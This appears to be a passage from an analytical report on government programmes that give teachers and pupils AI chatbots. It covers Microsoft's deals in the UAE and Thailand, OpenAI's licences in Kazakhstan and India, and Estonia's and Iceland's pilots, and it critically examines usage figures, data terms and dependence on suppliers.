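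Little evidence connects Microsoft's deal to this curriculum. Naim Yazbeck, who runs Microsoft in the Emirates, cited the curriculum as a sign of national leadership when describing the company's work with GEMS. The official account of the Cabinet's decision does not mention Microsoft, and nothing suggests that the company wrote any of the lessons.

Many pupils who study AI are not allowed to use a chatbot in class. Ata reported in *UAE sets strict new rules on generative AI in schools* that the UAE education ministry's rules for 2026 ban generative AI for children under 13 or below Year 7. The ministry wants to protect younger children from possible harm to their learning or behaviour, and to keep the early years for interaction, creativity and independent skills. Older pupils need a teacher's direct supervision and can't use the tools in exams. Nobody may enter a pupil's name, photograph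 or other personal data.

The ministry has approved four chatbots for students, Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, according to Ata's *Which AI tools can students use in UAE schools?*. So Microsoft's agreement did not exclude its competitors. The ministry's age limit matches Microsoft's own for Copilot.

Sheikh Mohammed argues for training teachers on the grounds that children taught with yesterday's methods lose their future. But officials have become more cautious about screens. In an interview for Tes' *Why the UAE is rolling out an AI literacy curriculum* (2026), the education minister, Sarah Al Amiri, discussed both AI lessons and plans to reduce screen use. *More AI and less screen time* (Abigael and Grassi, 2026) reports that schools are teaching AI through play, discussion and critical thinking to avoid relying more on devices. Dubai's regulator is also writing guidelines, due in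 2027, on when children should start using technology, according to *Dubai schools to receive new rules on AI use for children* (Abigael, 2026).

Local criticism in English has been mild and has concerned the curriculum more than Microsoft. In *The UAE wants to teach schoolchildren how to question AI*, Ben Jaafar (2026) called the plan visionary but said its success was conditional. According to the article's photo caption, without guidance many children will learn to use AI alone in their bedrooms. That is a good argument for lessons about AI, but a much weaker one for schools to supply a chatbot, since those children evidently have one already.

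Dubai is moving more slowly with another programme, in which educators from a few schools help design AI lessons before classroom pilots and a wider rollout. The port company DP World is supporting the programme. According to the Dubai Media Office, it should eventually reach about 80,500 private-school students and 3,600 teachers.

### Thailand's free courses for pupils

Thailand's programme is further along and better documented. In April 2025, Microsoft and the Thai government launched THAI Academy, a national AI training scheme (Microsoft, 2025). They planned to train 4,500 teachers, who would reach more than 400,000 students. Microsoft also planned to work with two government institutes to add its introductory AI material to the AI literacy curriculum for grades 4 to 12. This gives the company a more direct role in what children study than anything it has announced in the Emirates.

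The June 2025 partnership with the education and higher education ministries was larger. Microsoft would supply more than 200 free online courses in Thai, from basic to advanced, and the first phase would target more than 600,000 high-school students. The education ministry planned to add short AI lessons to its national learning platform for pupils to choose from, along with chatbots to help teachers adapt lesson plans. Microsoft did not promise pupils Copilot accounts as part of the partnership.

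The education minister at the time, Permpoon Chidchob, hoped that AI would give pupils access to subjects they were passionate about and help teachers offer an equal standard of education across the country. The government also wanted more than 10 million citizens to be AI-literate and more than 30,000 people to have trained as AI specialists by 2030.

The ministry hoped to reach 600,000 pupils. Optional online courses tend to attract people who are already interested and have time and a good internet connection, so far fewer could finish one. Neither Microsoft nor the ministry seems to have said how many pupils have started or completed a course.

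### Eighteen hours for teachers

Teacher training followed in October 2025, with a target of 150,000 teachers within a year. Microsoft (2025) describes three modules of about six hours each, taught live online, with recordings for some of those who missed a session.

- The opening module covers how AI works, AI literacy and responsible use.
- Another teaches staff to use AI on their Performance Agreements, which are part of how Thai teachers are assessed and advance in their careers.
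- The last deals with planning lessons, measuring pupils' progress and giving feedback.

Teachers get a certificate for each module they pass and a diploma if they pass all three. Participants could also attend a two-day workshop on making teaching materials with AI and enter a national competition. The winning team made a biology simulation of human reflexes, and one of the runners-up made a cartoon that teaches young children toilet hygiene.

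Spending a third of the course on Performance Agreements is shrewd, because it gives busy teachers an immediate reason to attend and saves them time on paperwork that pupils never see. But it leaves only about six hours in a full diploma for teaching with AI. Peru's laptop programme planned more than twice as many hours of training for its teachers, with little effect.

On paper, the Thai course is fairly neutral between products. Its module titles don't mention Copilot, and much of the content would apply to any chatbot. Microsoft's general courses for teachers are closer to product training. Microsoft describes its "AI for educators" series as a way to learn to teach with Microsoft 365 Copilot. *Microsoft Copilot 365*, a staff guide from Georgia College in the US, lists the history of AI, language models and responsible use among the series' topics, but the prompt-writing lessons are for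 Copilot and Microsoft's image generator. Microsoft's *Skill up for classroom impact* also directs teachers to Copilot Chat and its other classroom tools. The Thai partnership's courses for university students and the public include "Azure AI: Zero to Hero".

Some product training is unavoidable because teachers need a tool to practise on, and most of what they learn about checking a chatbot's answers will carry over to Gemini or ChatGPT. A ministry that wanted to avoid depending on one company could ask for the same exercises on two or three competing tools.

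Microsoft has used the job market to justify a Thai schools deal before. When it agreed some years ago to supply its online software to students and teachers across the country, it cited a forecast that 30% of skilled jobs would require Microsoft Office by 2020. It now argues that AI fluency is becoming a basic skill for work. Both claims could be right, but Microsoft sells a leading tool for each skill it recommends.

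### People reached and people using AI

The Thai government and Microsoft announced the results in April 2026, according to Asia Education Review's *AI For Teachers Upskills 160K Thai Educators In Thailand* (2026). Microsoft reported that 160,507 educators had met the training criteria and 135,560 had received certificates. The programme beat its target in about half the time allowed, which is an achievement for an online course. Microsoft doesn't specify whether educators had to complete all three modules or only one to meet the criteria, or how many teachers enrolled and dropped out.

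Microsoft also reports that the project "impacted" 3,326,065 students, about 21 for each teacher who met the criteria, but this figure is much weaker. It probably counts the pupils those teachers teach, which would include children whose teacher never used AI again. THAI Academy's earlier target assumed about 89 pupils per teacher, so the number of pupils reached depends heavily on the method of counting.

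The two agreements mix together giving people a chatbot, teaching them about AI, and counting everyone connected with either. A pupil can study algorithms for years without using a chatbot, as younger children in the Emirates do, and a teacher can pass a course without ever opening Copilot.

| Programme | Headline figure | What people get | Latest published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, with the AI ministry | 30,000 educators and 70,000 students | Training | About 25,000 educators trained, no student figure |
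| UAE, GEMS schools | 10,000 teachers and 150,000 students | Training, some access to tools | About 5,000 had begun by mid-2025 |
| UAE, private schools | Almost 10,000 teachers and students | Copilot and Learning Accelerators | None on use |
| UAE, AI curriculum | About 300,000 pupils | Lessons about AI | "Positive results", evaluation unpublished |
| Thailand, high schools | More than 600,000 students | Optional online courses | None on enrolment or completion |
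| Thailand, teachers | 150,000 | Up to 18 hours of training | 160,507 met the criteria |

Totals for teachers can also overlap. Alef and Microsoft trained 25,000. Saseendran (2026) reported in *UAE Ministry of Education trains over 24,000 educators, school support staff* that the Emirati education ministry planned a training week in August 2026, partly on AI, for more than 24,000 staff. Less than two weeks later, the Cabinet reviewed a plan to train 22,000 in using AI tools. Many of the same people are probably in all three groups, so adding the figures together would count them more than once.

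The closest thing to evidence of use is Microsoft's survey of 1,414 Thai school administrators and participating teachers. Among teachers who had adopted AI, 98% reported significantly more confidence, and the average time saved was four hours a week. Of all respondents, 99.7% said that AI significantly helps to reduce learning gaps. Such near-unanimity is a reason for suspicion. The supplier asked the questions, the respondents had taken part in its programme, and Microsoft doesn't explain how it chose them. They gave only their opinions about learning gaps, and nobody seems to have tested their pupils.

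Microsoft says the time savings total about 153,000 hours a year, equal to 95 full-time teachers. If all 160,507 trained teachers saved four hours a week, they would save about 640,000 hours each week. The yearly figure matches about 950 teachers saving four hours a week over a 40-week school year, so it probably covers only those in the survey. It is not reliable evidence of how much time the other 159,000 save.

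Microsoft runs Copilot, so it should easily be able to publish how many school accounts in each country use it in a typical month, without identifying anyone. Thailand could test whether the course changes anything by comparing teachers who took it with similar teachers still waiting for a place. The next programme offered to these teachers, Microsoft's worldwide Elevate for Educators, includes more free courses and another credential.

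## Kazakhstan and India: OpenAI's ChatGPT for teachers

OpenAI says 44,000 teachers in Kazakhstan used ChatGPT in the first month, after a Kazakh financial company paid for 165,000 licences. Microsoft has published no such count for Thailand or the Emirates. In India, OpenAI is giving licences away itself. In August 2025 it promised about half a million, some of them for teachers in government schools, but it doesn't appear to have said since how many of those teachers have one.

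### The agreement in Kazakhstan

Freedom Holding Corp., a brokerage group whose shares trade in New York, signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI in Washington on 6 November 2025, during President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev's visit to the United States. The other signatories were the telecoms company Kazakhtelecom and two Kazakh ministries, one for AI and digital development and one for science and higher education. According to gov.kz's *Kazakhstan and OpenAI sign Memorandum of understanding to advance ai-powered education*, educators and staff would get at least 165,000 licences a year for three years.

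According to Freedom Holding Corp. (2025), the company pays for ChatGPT Edu, and OpenAI supplies it with support in Kazakh and Russian. The government coordinates the rollout and aligns it with the national education framework and teachers' professional development. Neither the ministry's announcement nor Freedom's gives a price or commits anyone to measuring whether pupils learn more.

The government signed the memorandum, but it doesn't seem to be a party to the main contract. DKNews.kz's *ChatGPT Edu to be introduced in Kazakhstan's schools and universities* names only OpenAI, Freedom and Bilim Group, a Kazakh education-software company, and adds that the project uses no state money or outside grants. That is a good bargain for the treasury, but it may leave the ministries with little legal control over a service they are building into teachers' working day.

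Freedom has commercial reasons to sponsor the program. Teachers activate their accounts through BilimClass, a school platform, and Bilim Group connects ChatGPT to the country's education systems. Ак Жайык's article *Тимур Турлов* presents Bilim Group as part of Freedom's expansion through education technology and puts its reach at 70% of educational processes. Freedom therefore gains if more teachers sign in to BilimClass, regardless of what they do with ChatGPT.

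The deal also brought Freedom publicity. Its head, Timur Turlov, said the deal should help Kazakh education make "a kind of quantum leap forward", according to *Timur Turlov explained how OpenAI licenses will be distributed for Kazakhstan* (2026). Freedom's shares rose about 1% the day after the signing, while the American market fell. But Oninvest reported that Freedom had also announced an AI computing centre with $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips, and investors probably cared more about that.

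### What ChatGPT Edu contains, and where the data go

ChatGPT Edu offers OpenAI's latest models, data analysis, document summaries and controls for administrators. Freedom lists several features that it says the free version lacks:

- unlimited uploads of documents and datasets;
- custom GPTs, which are versions of the chatbot that a teacher sets up for one subject, task or marking scheme;
- connections to the software that schools use to manage courses;
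- workspaces for keeping assignments, feedback and grades in folders.

Kazakhstan's education ministry expects teachers to use ChatGPT in Kazakh, Russian and English. This is useful because the same teacher often has to prepare material in more than one language.

Neither the AI ministry nor Freedom said where OpenAI would store the conversations. They promised "enterprise-grade security" and stronger privacy controls, but neither means that the data stays in the country. What teachers type probably leaves Kazakhstan, since an American company runs the service. Kupbayeva's *Kazakh Ministry reminds users of ChatGPT’s data privacy setting* reported that the digital ministry had earlier reminded the general public about that setting.

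The school licences are for staff, but they also affect pupils. The education ministry wants teachers to use the chatbot for a first analysis of pupils' work and for individual feedback, according to El.kz's *ChatGPT Edu in Kazakhstan* (2026), although the teacher still decides the final grade. Pupils' writing will therefore be entered into ChatGPT, sometimes with their names on it, and the edition's data terms can't prevent teachers from pasting in more than the task needs.

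In May 2026, Tokayev issued a decree requiring stronger protection of pupils' personal data and national standards for AI-generated lesson content, assessment and academic integrity. The standards were due by 1 September, months after teachers started using the chatbot.

### The rollout in 2026

The figure of "165,000 educators" is slightly imprecise because it includes administrators and participants in Astana Hub, a centre for technology companies. According to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Moves Early on AI in Education Through OpenAI Partnership*, 100,000 licences were for staff in preschools, schools and vocational colleges, 62,800 were for administrators and university teachers, and 2,200 went to Astana Hub participants.

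In March the education ministry described the project as a pilot, although DKNews.kz's *Kazakhstan rolls out AI in schools*, written for the launch, says it is not one. At that point the ministry planned to hand out another 100,000 licences in the second half of the year, for a total of 200,000 teachers. If the university and Astana Hub licences are additional to those 200,000, the total would be 265,000, well above the number Freedom said it had bought. The ministry doesn't appear to have explained who would pay for the second batch or confirmed that it arrived.

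The best usage figures are those OpenAI (2026) published on 20 May. More than 84,000 educators across all 20 regions had completed "AI-readiness training", and 44,000 active educators had sent 1.5 million prompts in the first month. That is about 34 prompts each, or just over one a day. Nine in ten of the educators surveyed said ChatGPT Edu was useful for their work.

These are respectable numbers for a first month. A little over a quarter of the licences were in use, and many teachers may not yet have received theirs. But at least 40,000 of those who finished the training were not active that month, and OpenAI doesn't define "active", so it could include someone who tried the chatbot once. OpenAI also doesn't state how many people answered the survey or how long the training lasted. Teachers may need a fair amount of training. gov.kz's *Kazakhstan entered the TOP 30 countries* reports that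 people aged 18 to 34 make 72% of requests, so many older teachers are probably starting with little experience.

Later official figures count licences handed out, which is a weaker measure than usage. In June the science ministry said that all 165,000 had gone to institutions, teachers, students and researchers, according to Forbes.kz's *OpenAI запустила в Казахстане масштабный проект* (2026). An OpenAI delegation visited the country that week to hold workshops for officials, university heads and businesses. In August officials in the western region of Atyrau reported about 5,000 licensed educators, according to Ак Жайык's *От ChatGPT до новых школ*. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published usage figures for any month after the first, when curiosity would have been highest.

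Public complaints have been more about the government's slowness than about ChatGPT. In late August Tokayev told a conference of educators that the government had not properly carried out his May decree in time for the new school year, which he called "a major shortcoming". He didn't specify which deadlines it had missed. According to The Times of Central Asia's *Tokayev Criticizes Delays in Kazakhstan’s School AI Rollout* (2026), the decree covers much more than the OpenAI licences, including AI lessons for pupils and a trial of personalised learning that was due to start in ten small rural schools in September and reach another 300 in January 2027.

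ChatGPT also has competition in Kazakh schools. Officials in Almaty, the largest city, said in July that more than 200,000 people in the city's education system were already using AI platforms (Тихонова, 2026, *Не подсказка, а инструмент*). As examples, they named Google's Gemini and NotebookLM and the design tool Canva, but not ChatGPT. They also planned to let pupils use AI officially at school. Tokayev's decree sets no minimum age for this.

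Tokayev discussed the partnership again on 19 November 2026, telling a forum on higher education that university teachers had received ChatGPT Edu thanks to OpenAI (Гринько, 2026, *Токаев рассказал о партнерстве Казахстана с OpenAI*). He gave no figures for its use or its effect on learning. He also praised KazLLM and AlemLLM, language models that Kazakh scientists had helped develop and that could one day give the government an alternative.

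### Half a million licences for India

India has more students on ChatGPT than any other country, according to OpenAI. On 25 August 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced a Learning Accelerator for the country and planned to distribute about half a million licences, with training, over the next six months. It named three channels:

- the Ministry of Education, for teachers of classes 1 to 12 in government schools;
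- the All India Council for Technical Education, which regulates technical colleges, for their staff and students;
- the Association for Reinventing School Education, for teachers at its member schools.

OpenAI did not say how it would divide the licences among the three. India has around ten million schoolteachers, so even if all the licences went to them, only about one in twenty would get one. The ministry was to help identify government schools where ChatGPT could be useful to teachers.

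How long each licence lasts is also unclear. OpenAI's announcement allows six months for distributing them but gives no length for an individual licence.

OpenAI also announced a $500,000 research grant to the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, a leading public engineering university. Its researchers will run long-term studies of how AI can improve learning and teaching, drawing on cognitive neuroscience. The company promised to share the findings openly and to use them in developing its products, but it set no date for the first results.

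Leah Belsky, OpenAI's head of education, said the company donated the licences to learn how 500,000 users, mostly educators, work with ChatGPT and then repeat what succeeds. She said it was not trying to make money from the licences "as of now", according to Rediff's *500K Free ChatGPT Licences for India* (2025). Herald Goa's *OpenAI Offers 500,000 Free ChatGPT Licences in India* reported in its headline that OpenAI had ruled out a paid education push, a much firmer claim than hers. The same article reports that OpenAI called India a "lighthouse" for its worldwide education strategy.

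### Cheap ChatGPT for the same teachers

Indian teachers can get a better version of ChatGPT without going through the ministry. The August announcement also advertised ChatGPT Go, a consumer subscription made for India at ₹399 (about $4.50) a month. That November, OpenAI began giving a free year of Go to people in India who signed up. The company has continued to court Indian users. In October 2026 it was building Hindi voices for its products, according to Business Standard's *India is shaping how OpenAI builds products, says CTO Vijaye Raji* (2026). In November it offered researchers in India a free year of the more expensive Plus plan, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI offers 12 months of free ChatGPT Plus to researchers in India* (2026).

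These offers made the school licences less valuable to teachers. Half a million Go subscriptions would cost a little over $2 million a month at the list price, but once anyone could get Go for free, a school licence mainly added training, some extra features, and the administrator controls and data terms of an education edition.

The data terms matter most. If a teacher marks essays on a personal account, OpenAI may use pupils' work for training unless she changes the setting. Pupils who are old enough can also take up a consumer offer, and the school then has no say in how they use it. The free year of ChatGPT Go probably increased Indian pupils' use of ChatGPT for homework more than the Learning Accelerator did.

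### What India has received

The six-month distribution period ended in February 2026. In September, Raghav Gupta, who runs OpenAI's education work in India and the Asia-Pacific region, said the company was providing more than 100,000 ChatGPT Edu licences in India, according to *India is OpenAI's biggest student market globally* (Dhruvaraj, 2026). The institutions he named include two national management schools, a leading public medical institute and several private universities.

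That is about a fifth of the number promised, and these licences may not count towards the promise. Gupta described them as part of OpenAI's "larger higher education partnerships", which may be separate agreements. His only example from a school was Delhi Public School Bangalore North, a private school where more than 350 educators had completed an OpenAI course, which is different from holding a licence.

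OpenAI publishes user numbers for Kazakhstan and Estonia but not for Indian government schools, which suggests that distribution of licences in those schools has gone slowly, though the company may have handed out many without announcing it. Possible reasons for slow progress are that states run most of India's government schools, so an agreement with the national ministry is only a beginning, and that many schools have poor internet connections or few computers.

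Gupta said that what matters is whether students learn better, however much AI they use, and that it was too early to judge the long-term effect of the university partnerships. He also said that giving schools access to tools was not enough for responsible adoption. By that standard, the original target of half a million licences was a poor description of the programme's purpose.

### Education for Countries

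In January 2026 OpenAI turned its separate agreements with governments into a standard offer called Education for Countries. According to OpenAI (2026), the first eight members were Estonia, Greece, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, the United Arab Emirates, and the conference of Italian university rectors. India, which has the most student users, was not among them. The Emirates joined despite their agreement with Microsoft.

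Members get ChatGPT Edu, including its study mode, and can adapt it to local priorities. They also get training and certificates for teachers and students, and contact with other members. By May the offer also included Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and access to OpenAI's models for developers who want to build their own tools. OpenAI has not published a standard price, and Kazakhstan's arrangement with Freedom suggests that each member finds its own way to pay.

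OpenAI says it wants to close a "capability overhang", the gap between what AI can do and what people use it for. The gap is real, and closing it would also bring the company many more users.

OpenAI usually starts with teachers. University students already have access, while high-school pupils start with small pilots that OpenAI designs with local leaders. OpenAI reported in May that more than a million students in Jordan had used Siraj, a national AI assistant for education. That seems inconsistent with starting small, unless the approach doesn't apply to Siraj because the Jordanian government runs it.

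In return, members agree to take part in research. OpenAI says deployments "begin as research partnerships" and use its Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, a set of tools for tracking AI's effect on learners. The most developed example is in Estonia, where the University of Tartu and Stanford are studying 20,000 students who use an adapted version of ChatGPT. OpenAI has promised to publish the findings.

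Much less is public about the research in Kazakhstan. Valerie Focke, who leads OpenAI's education work in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told The Astana Times that continuing research would support the rollout and measure its effects, but she didn't name a study or a university. She was still confident that OpenAI could "deliver net positive learning outcomes", and argued that small experiments would not transform a school system. That may be true, but they can show a ministry whether a large programme is worthwhile.

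Measuring learning will also be harder in Kazakhstan than in Estonia, because the schoolteachers have the chatbot and their pupils don't. If a teacher saves an hour on lesson plans, the pupils gain only if the plans are as good as before or the teacher spends the hour on them. Most of what OpenAI has published about the first members doesn't cover effects on learning. In Slovakia, more than nine in ten university educators who answered an early survey said they were more productive and saved about five hours a week. For Greece, OpenAI reported that 21 start-ups had won places in a business programme.

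The scheme is still growing. Singapore joined in May 2026, and OpenAI is supporting tools built by the country's education ministry and government engineers, including one that helps pupils practise their mother tongues. Armenia's public schools gained access to ChatGPT Edu from the 2026–27 school year, according to PAN.am's *Armenian public schools gain access to ChatGPT Edu* (2026).

### When the free licences end

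| | Kazakhstan | India |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Freedom Holding | OpenAI |
| Licences promised | At least 165,000 a year for three years | About 500,000 |
| Main recipients | School and university staff | Teachers, and students at technical colleges |
| Length of a licence | One year | Not stated |
| Research | Promised, no study named | $500,000 for IIT Madras |
| Latest figures | 44,000 active in the first month | More than 100,000 licences at universities and other institutions, none given for government schools |

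Kazakhstan has a firmer promise than India. Freedom bought annual licences that teachers began using in spring 2026, so the first should expire in spring 2027, and the memorandum includes plans for two more years. Because teachers sign in through BilimClass, Freedom has a reason to keep paying. But its main business is brokerage, which has bad years, and a new owner or strategy could end the sponsorship. The education ministry would then have to either find the money and negotiate with OpenAI as a customer for the first time, or move its teachers to something else.

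In India, OpenAI is both the donor and the supplier. It can extend a licence for very little, since an unused account costs it almost nothing. It can also stop whenever the licences no longer serve its plans, and Belsky's "as of now" leaves room for that. A teacher who has come to rely on ChatGPT could then become a paying customer herself, at ₹399 a month.

The features that make ChatGPT Edu useful also make it hard to leave. After a year, a teacher may have built custom GPTs for each class and filled folders with assignments and feedback, most of which she would have to rebuild in Gemini or a national model. The University of Tartu's *ChatGPT Education* shows how this can start. When staff who already had a personal account under their university address accept the invitation, they can transfer its data and have the old account deleted. Their past work is then in an account that depends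 on the university's contract, which ran for one year, to 5 December 2026.

Ministries could prepare for this before teachers come to depend on the tool. They could ask for a published renewal price, several months' notice and a way to export custom GPTs and files in a format other products can read. No such terms appear in the public accounts of the Kazakh or Indian programme. Without them, many teachers would probably switch to the free public version and keep marking pupils' work there, where the school edition's data terms don't apply.

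## Estonia and Iceland: countries that set their own conditions

Estonia had OpenAI change how ChatGPT behaves before its pupils used it in school. The Estonian version responds to schoolwork with questions. About 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11 gained access to it from late January 2026, but by May fewer than a third were using it in a given month. A trial is measuring whether it helps them learn, but no results seem to have come out by late November. Iceland gave chatbots to several hundred teachers and excluded pupils.

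### From Tiger Leap to AI Leap

Estonia's programme, AI Leap (TI-Hüpe in Estonian), is named after Tiger Leap, which put computers and internet access into every Estonian school in the 1990s. The e-Governance Academy, an Estonian organisation that advises on digital government, points out that the state had to bring computers to schools for Tiger Leap, whereas pupils already had AI on their phones when AI Leap began.

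The poll that helped prompt the programme was probably a 2024 national survey of 15,631 pupils in grades 6 to 12, reported in Granström and Oppi's *Student engagement with AI tools in learning*. Piret Oppi, who now manages a programme at AI Leap, summarised it in *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht. Of the upper-secondary pupils surveyed, 90% had used AI for learning. Ten months later, 47% of teachers said they had never used AI for work.

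The 90% may include pupils who had tried a chatbot only once or twice, so it doesn't show how many were having one do their assignments, which was the government's main worry. A University of Tartu study put pupils' use at just over 60%, according to ERR News' *Students may not be interested in using AI developed with state participation*. A ban looks hard to enforce at either level of use.

President Alar Karis started the initiative. According to Estonia.ee, the country's official promotional site, the president's digital council and the education ministry developed it with help from technology entrepreneurs, including Taavet Hinrikus and Jaan Tallinn. Ivo Visak, a former teacher and head teacher, leads the foundation set up in 2025 to run it. Apolitical's *AI Leap*, a case study on a website for public servants, puts the first-year budget at €4 million, or about €160 for each pupil and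 teacher. The ministry pays half, and private partners such as the telecoms company Telia pay the rest. OpenAI's price for the pupils' accounts doesn't seem to be public.

The original plan, described in Eurydice's *Estonia* (2025), was to give 20,000 pupils and 3,000 teachers access from 1 September 2025. The number of teachers grew to about 5,000. From August they had premium versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, training, and a group in each school where they could compare what worked.

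Pupils had to wait because Estonian schools had no legal basis for using AI applications in lessons, and the rules on minors' data were also an obstacle. An amendment in December 2025 resolved both problems. By then about 900 pupils had tested the new chatbot, and the others received it from late January. Teachers had about five months to practise before their pupils got access, partly because of this unplanned legal delay.

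### A chatbot that answers with questions

Researchers at the University of Tartu worked with OpenAI on Iti, the pupils' app, which runs on ChatGPT Edu. Apolitical gives the example of a pupil who asks for an essay about Greek gods. Ordinary ChatGPT writes a polished essay, while Iti first asks what the essay is for and whether the pupil is short of time, so the pupil has to think about the task before getting any help.

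Estonian educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for how a good tutor behaves, and the developers keep testing the app against them and adjusting it when it falls short. Under these criteria, a tutor should help pupils plan, prompt them to find their own mistakes, ask them to explain their reasoning and reassure them that confusion is part of learning. It should also suggest ways to practise the same skill in a new setting.

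According to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*, the foundation's own developers do this partly by rewriting the model's standing instructions, the method OpenAI used for study mode. The Estonian app goes further by building the whole product around questions, so a pupil who wants a finished essay has to use another tool.

Apolitical reports that Iti uses only Estonian outside language lessons and gives brief replies to avoid overloading pupils. Visak told GovInsider that pupils treat AI tools like "diaries", mixing schoolwork with personal matters. The developers therefore want Iti to refer a pupil in distress to Estonian youth services and the 112 emergency number rather than to American ones. Under a recent law, a pupil's conversations count as private correspondence, and teachers can't read them without the pupil's explicit consent.

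### The suppliers

*For whom and when*, from AI Leap's early website, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft as companies in negotiations. OpenAI and Google ended up supplying tools. Teachers can use both ChatGPT and Gemini, and Visak told Eesti Elu, a newspaper for Estonians in Canada, that pupils would get customised versions of both. AI Leap's released usage figures for pupils cover only the ChatGPT version.

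It isn't clear how the talks with Anthropic and Microsoft ended. The ministry's launch announcement named Anthropic alongside OpenAI. GovInsider at first listed Anthropic among the app's developers, then corrected the article in April 2026 to say that Anthropic had not been involved. The companies may have disliked Estonia's conditions, or Estonia may have decided that two suppliers were enough.

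### How many pupils use it

AI Leap has been unusually open about its weak results. The slide deck *TI-hüpe programm 2025/26* (Visak, 2026) compares ChatGPT use in May with the foundation's own targets.

| May 2026 | Pupils | Teachers | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited to open an account | 19,674 | 5,174 | |
| Opened one | 12,417 (63%) | 3,895 (75%) | 80% |
| Used it that month, as a share of accounts opened | 5,705 (46%) | 2,113 (54%) | 60% |
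| Used it that month, as a share of everyone invited | 29% | 41% | |

The programme missed its targets for both groups, and missed by more among pupils. The trend isn't encouraging either. Apolitical reports that in March just under half of the 7,700 pupils with accounts used the app every week. In May, 46% of a larger group used it at least once, a much less demanding measure. Either the pupils who joined later were less keen or the early ones lost interest.

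Pupils' opinions of the app were lukewarm. In a spring survey, 182 pupils gave it an average satisfaction score of 3.07, presumably out of five, against a target of 4.2. They gave it 3.21 for helping them learn. While 20% would warmly recommend it, almost half were critics, so its net promoter score (the first share minus the second) was −27.5. The sample is small and Visak doesn't explain who chose to answer, so the exact scores deserve little weight, but they fit the usage figures.

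The pupils' main complaint was that the app asks too many questions. Some found the Estonian-only setting confusing when studying foreign languages, and some said ordinary ChatGPT was better. Others liked the questions, and one compared the app to an assistant teacher that never gives the answer away.

Helis Luks, a Tartu student who interned at AI Leap, found a similar split in 33 interviews with pupils and teachers at five schools. According to her article, Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026), pupils said the app explained things well and made them think, but some of its guiding questions were too simple and it sometimes made things up. Schools also differed widely. At some, people couldn't create an account or change a password, so account problems, rather than the questions, may explain part of the low use.

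The complaint about questions continued into the second school year. Kaisa Tamkivi, head of development at a leading Tallinn school, said in November 2026 that some pupils prefer another chatbot that gives them the answer at once, according to Kuulutaja's *TI-Hüppe esimene õppeaasta* (2026). Nobody seems to have counted how many pupils have gone back to ordinary chatbots or never stopped using them.

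The 900 early testers had been more positive, and Apolitical reports that they liked being asked questions. They may have been keener than average. A tutor's questions are also easier to appreciate during a trial than late at night with an essay due.

### What changed for teachers

Teachers adopted AI faster than pupils adopted Iti. AI Leap surveyed 1,117 teachers in late 2025 and 880 the following spring, by which time more than 90% had used AI at work. They reported saving an average of 1.8 hours a week, which is probably more believable than the four hours in Microsoft's Thai survey.

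Other changes were slower. Between the two surveys, the share of teachers who had changed homework because of AI rose from 66% to 71%, and the share who had changed how they give feedback rose from 43% to 48%. Only 31% had changed how they assess pupils, up from 29%. Differences in who answered the surveys could explain rises this small. Most teachers had already changed homework when only the 900 testers had the new chatbot, which suggests that ordinary chatbots had forced the change.

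Teachers' groups were active in 67% of the schools. Visak prefers these to one-off courses because, he says, teachers quickly forget what they learned once they are back in the classroom. Peru's experience with laptop training supports that. But the groups need time and support from the head teacher. Some of the teachers' early work with AI has also been poor, and Visak said in November that pupils have learned to spot the hurried material their teachers generate and call it "AI slop".

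AI Leap and two youth organisations held discussions with 950 pupils at 18 schools between March and May. The pupils wanted clearer rules for using AI, and they most often said that it can't replace teachers and classmates, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Noored tahavad tehisaru kasutamiseks selgeid kokkuleppeid* (2026).

### The trial

The University of Tartu is running a randomized trial of the app with Stanford University and OpenAI. The researchers combine standardised tests with pupils' chat logs and track motivation, persistence, study habits and how well pupils manage their own learning. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) says the measurements will cover nearly 20,000 pupils over several months. Visak's slides give a figure of more than 9,000, which may be the number who agreed to take part.

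According to reports from the spring, findings were expected in 2026. The timetable in the slides is slower, with interim results during the 2026–27 school year and the full impact study in 2027–28.

The public descriptions don't specify what the researchers assign at random. Estonia decided to offer the app to the whole country at once so that all pupils would have the same chance to use it, which makes it hard to find a comparison group without access. By May, 130 schools had signed up for the pupils' app, against 154 for the teachers' version, but schools that choose to wait are a poor comparison because they differ from the others. The researchers could still compare different versions of the app, or randomly encourage some pupils to use it more.

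Low use is another problem for the trial. An average gain of 0.15 standard deviations among pupils who use the app would be a good result. But if only 29% of those with access use it, the average gain across the whole group would be about 0.04, which is hard to detect even with 9,000 pupils. A finding of no effect could then mean either that the app doesn't work or that too few pupils used it, and the chat logs will be important for determining which.

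OpenAI has published early results from one related trial of study mode. More than 300 college students prepared for two exams, some with study mode and others with search engines and YouTube but no AI. Students offered study mode scored roughly 15% higher in microeconomics, but in neuroscience the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Because the trial compared study mode with no AI, it doesn't show whether a questioning chatbot is better than the ordinary one Estonia's pupils already have.

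### Iceland's pilot for teachers

Iceland began a national pilot in the same school year. Singer reported in January 2026 that several hundred teachers were trying Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude for tasks such as planning lessons, to find out where the chatbots help or cause problems. Researchers at the University of Iceland planned to study afterward how the teachers had used them.

Pupils would not take part for now, partly because officials feared that relying on chatbots in class could weaken important parts of teaching and learning. Thordis Sigurdardottir, director of the national agency for education and school services, said using less brain power or critical thinking was "definitely not what we want".

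Tinna Arnardottir, who teaches business at a high school near Reykjavik, said she used Claude to make a game that helps students see whether they would suit sales, marketing or management. Frida Gylfadottir, who teaches English at the same school, said she uploaded vocabulary lists to a chatbot to make word games and quizzes, which she checks for mistakes before her students see them.

This condition is easy to enforce and requires little of the suppliers, who don't have to build a special version or verify children's ages. No pupil's conversations end up on their servers, though teachers could still paste in pupils' work. Using two companies' products also lets Iceland compare them before committing to either.

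The pilot can't show what happens when pupils use a chatbot in class, and it doesn't address the ones they use at home. Arnardottir said that students "are trusting AI blindly". Both teachers concluded that schools have to teach pupils to use chatbots critically, which is harder if pupils never use one in lessons.

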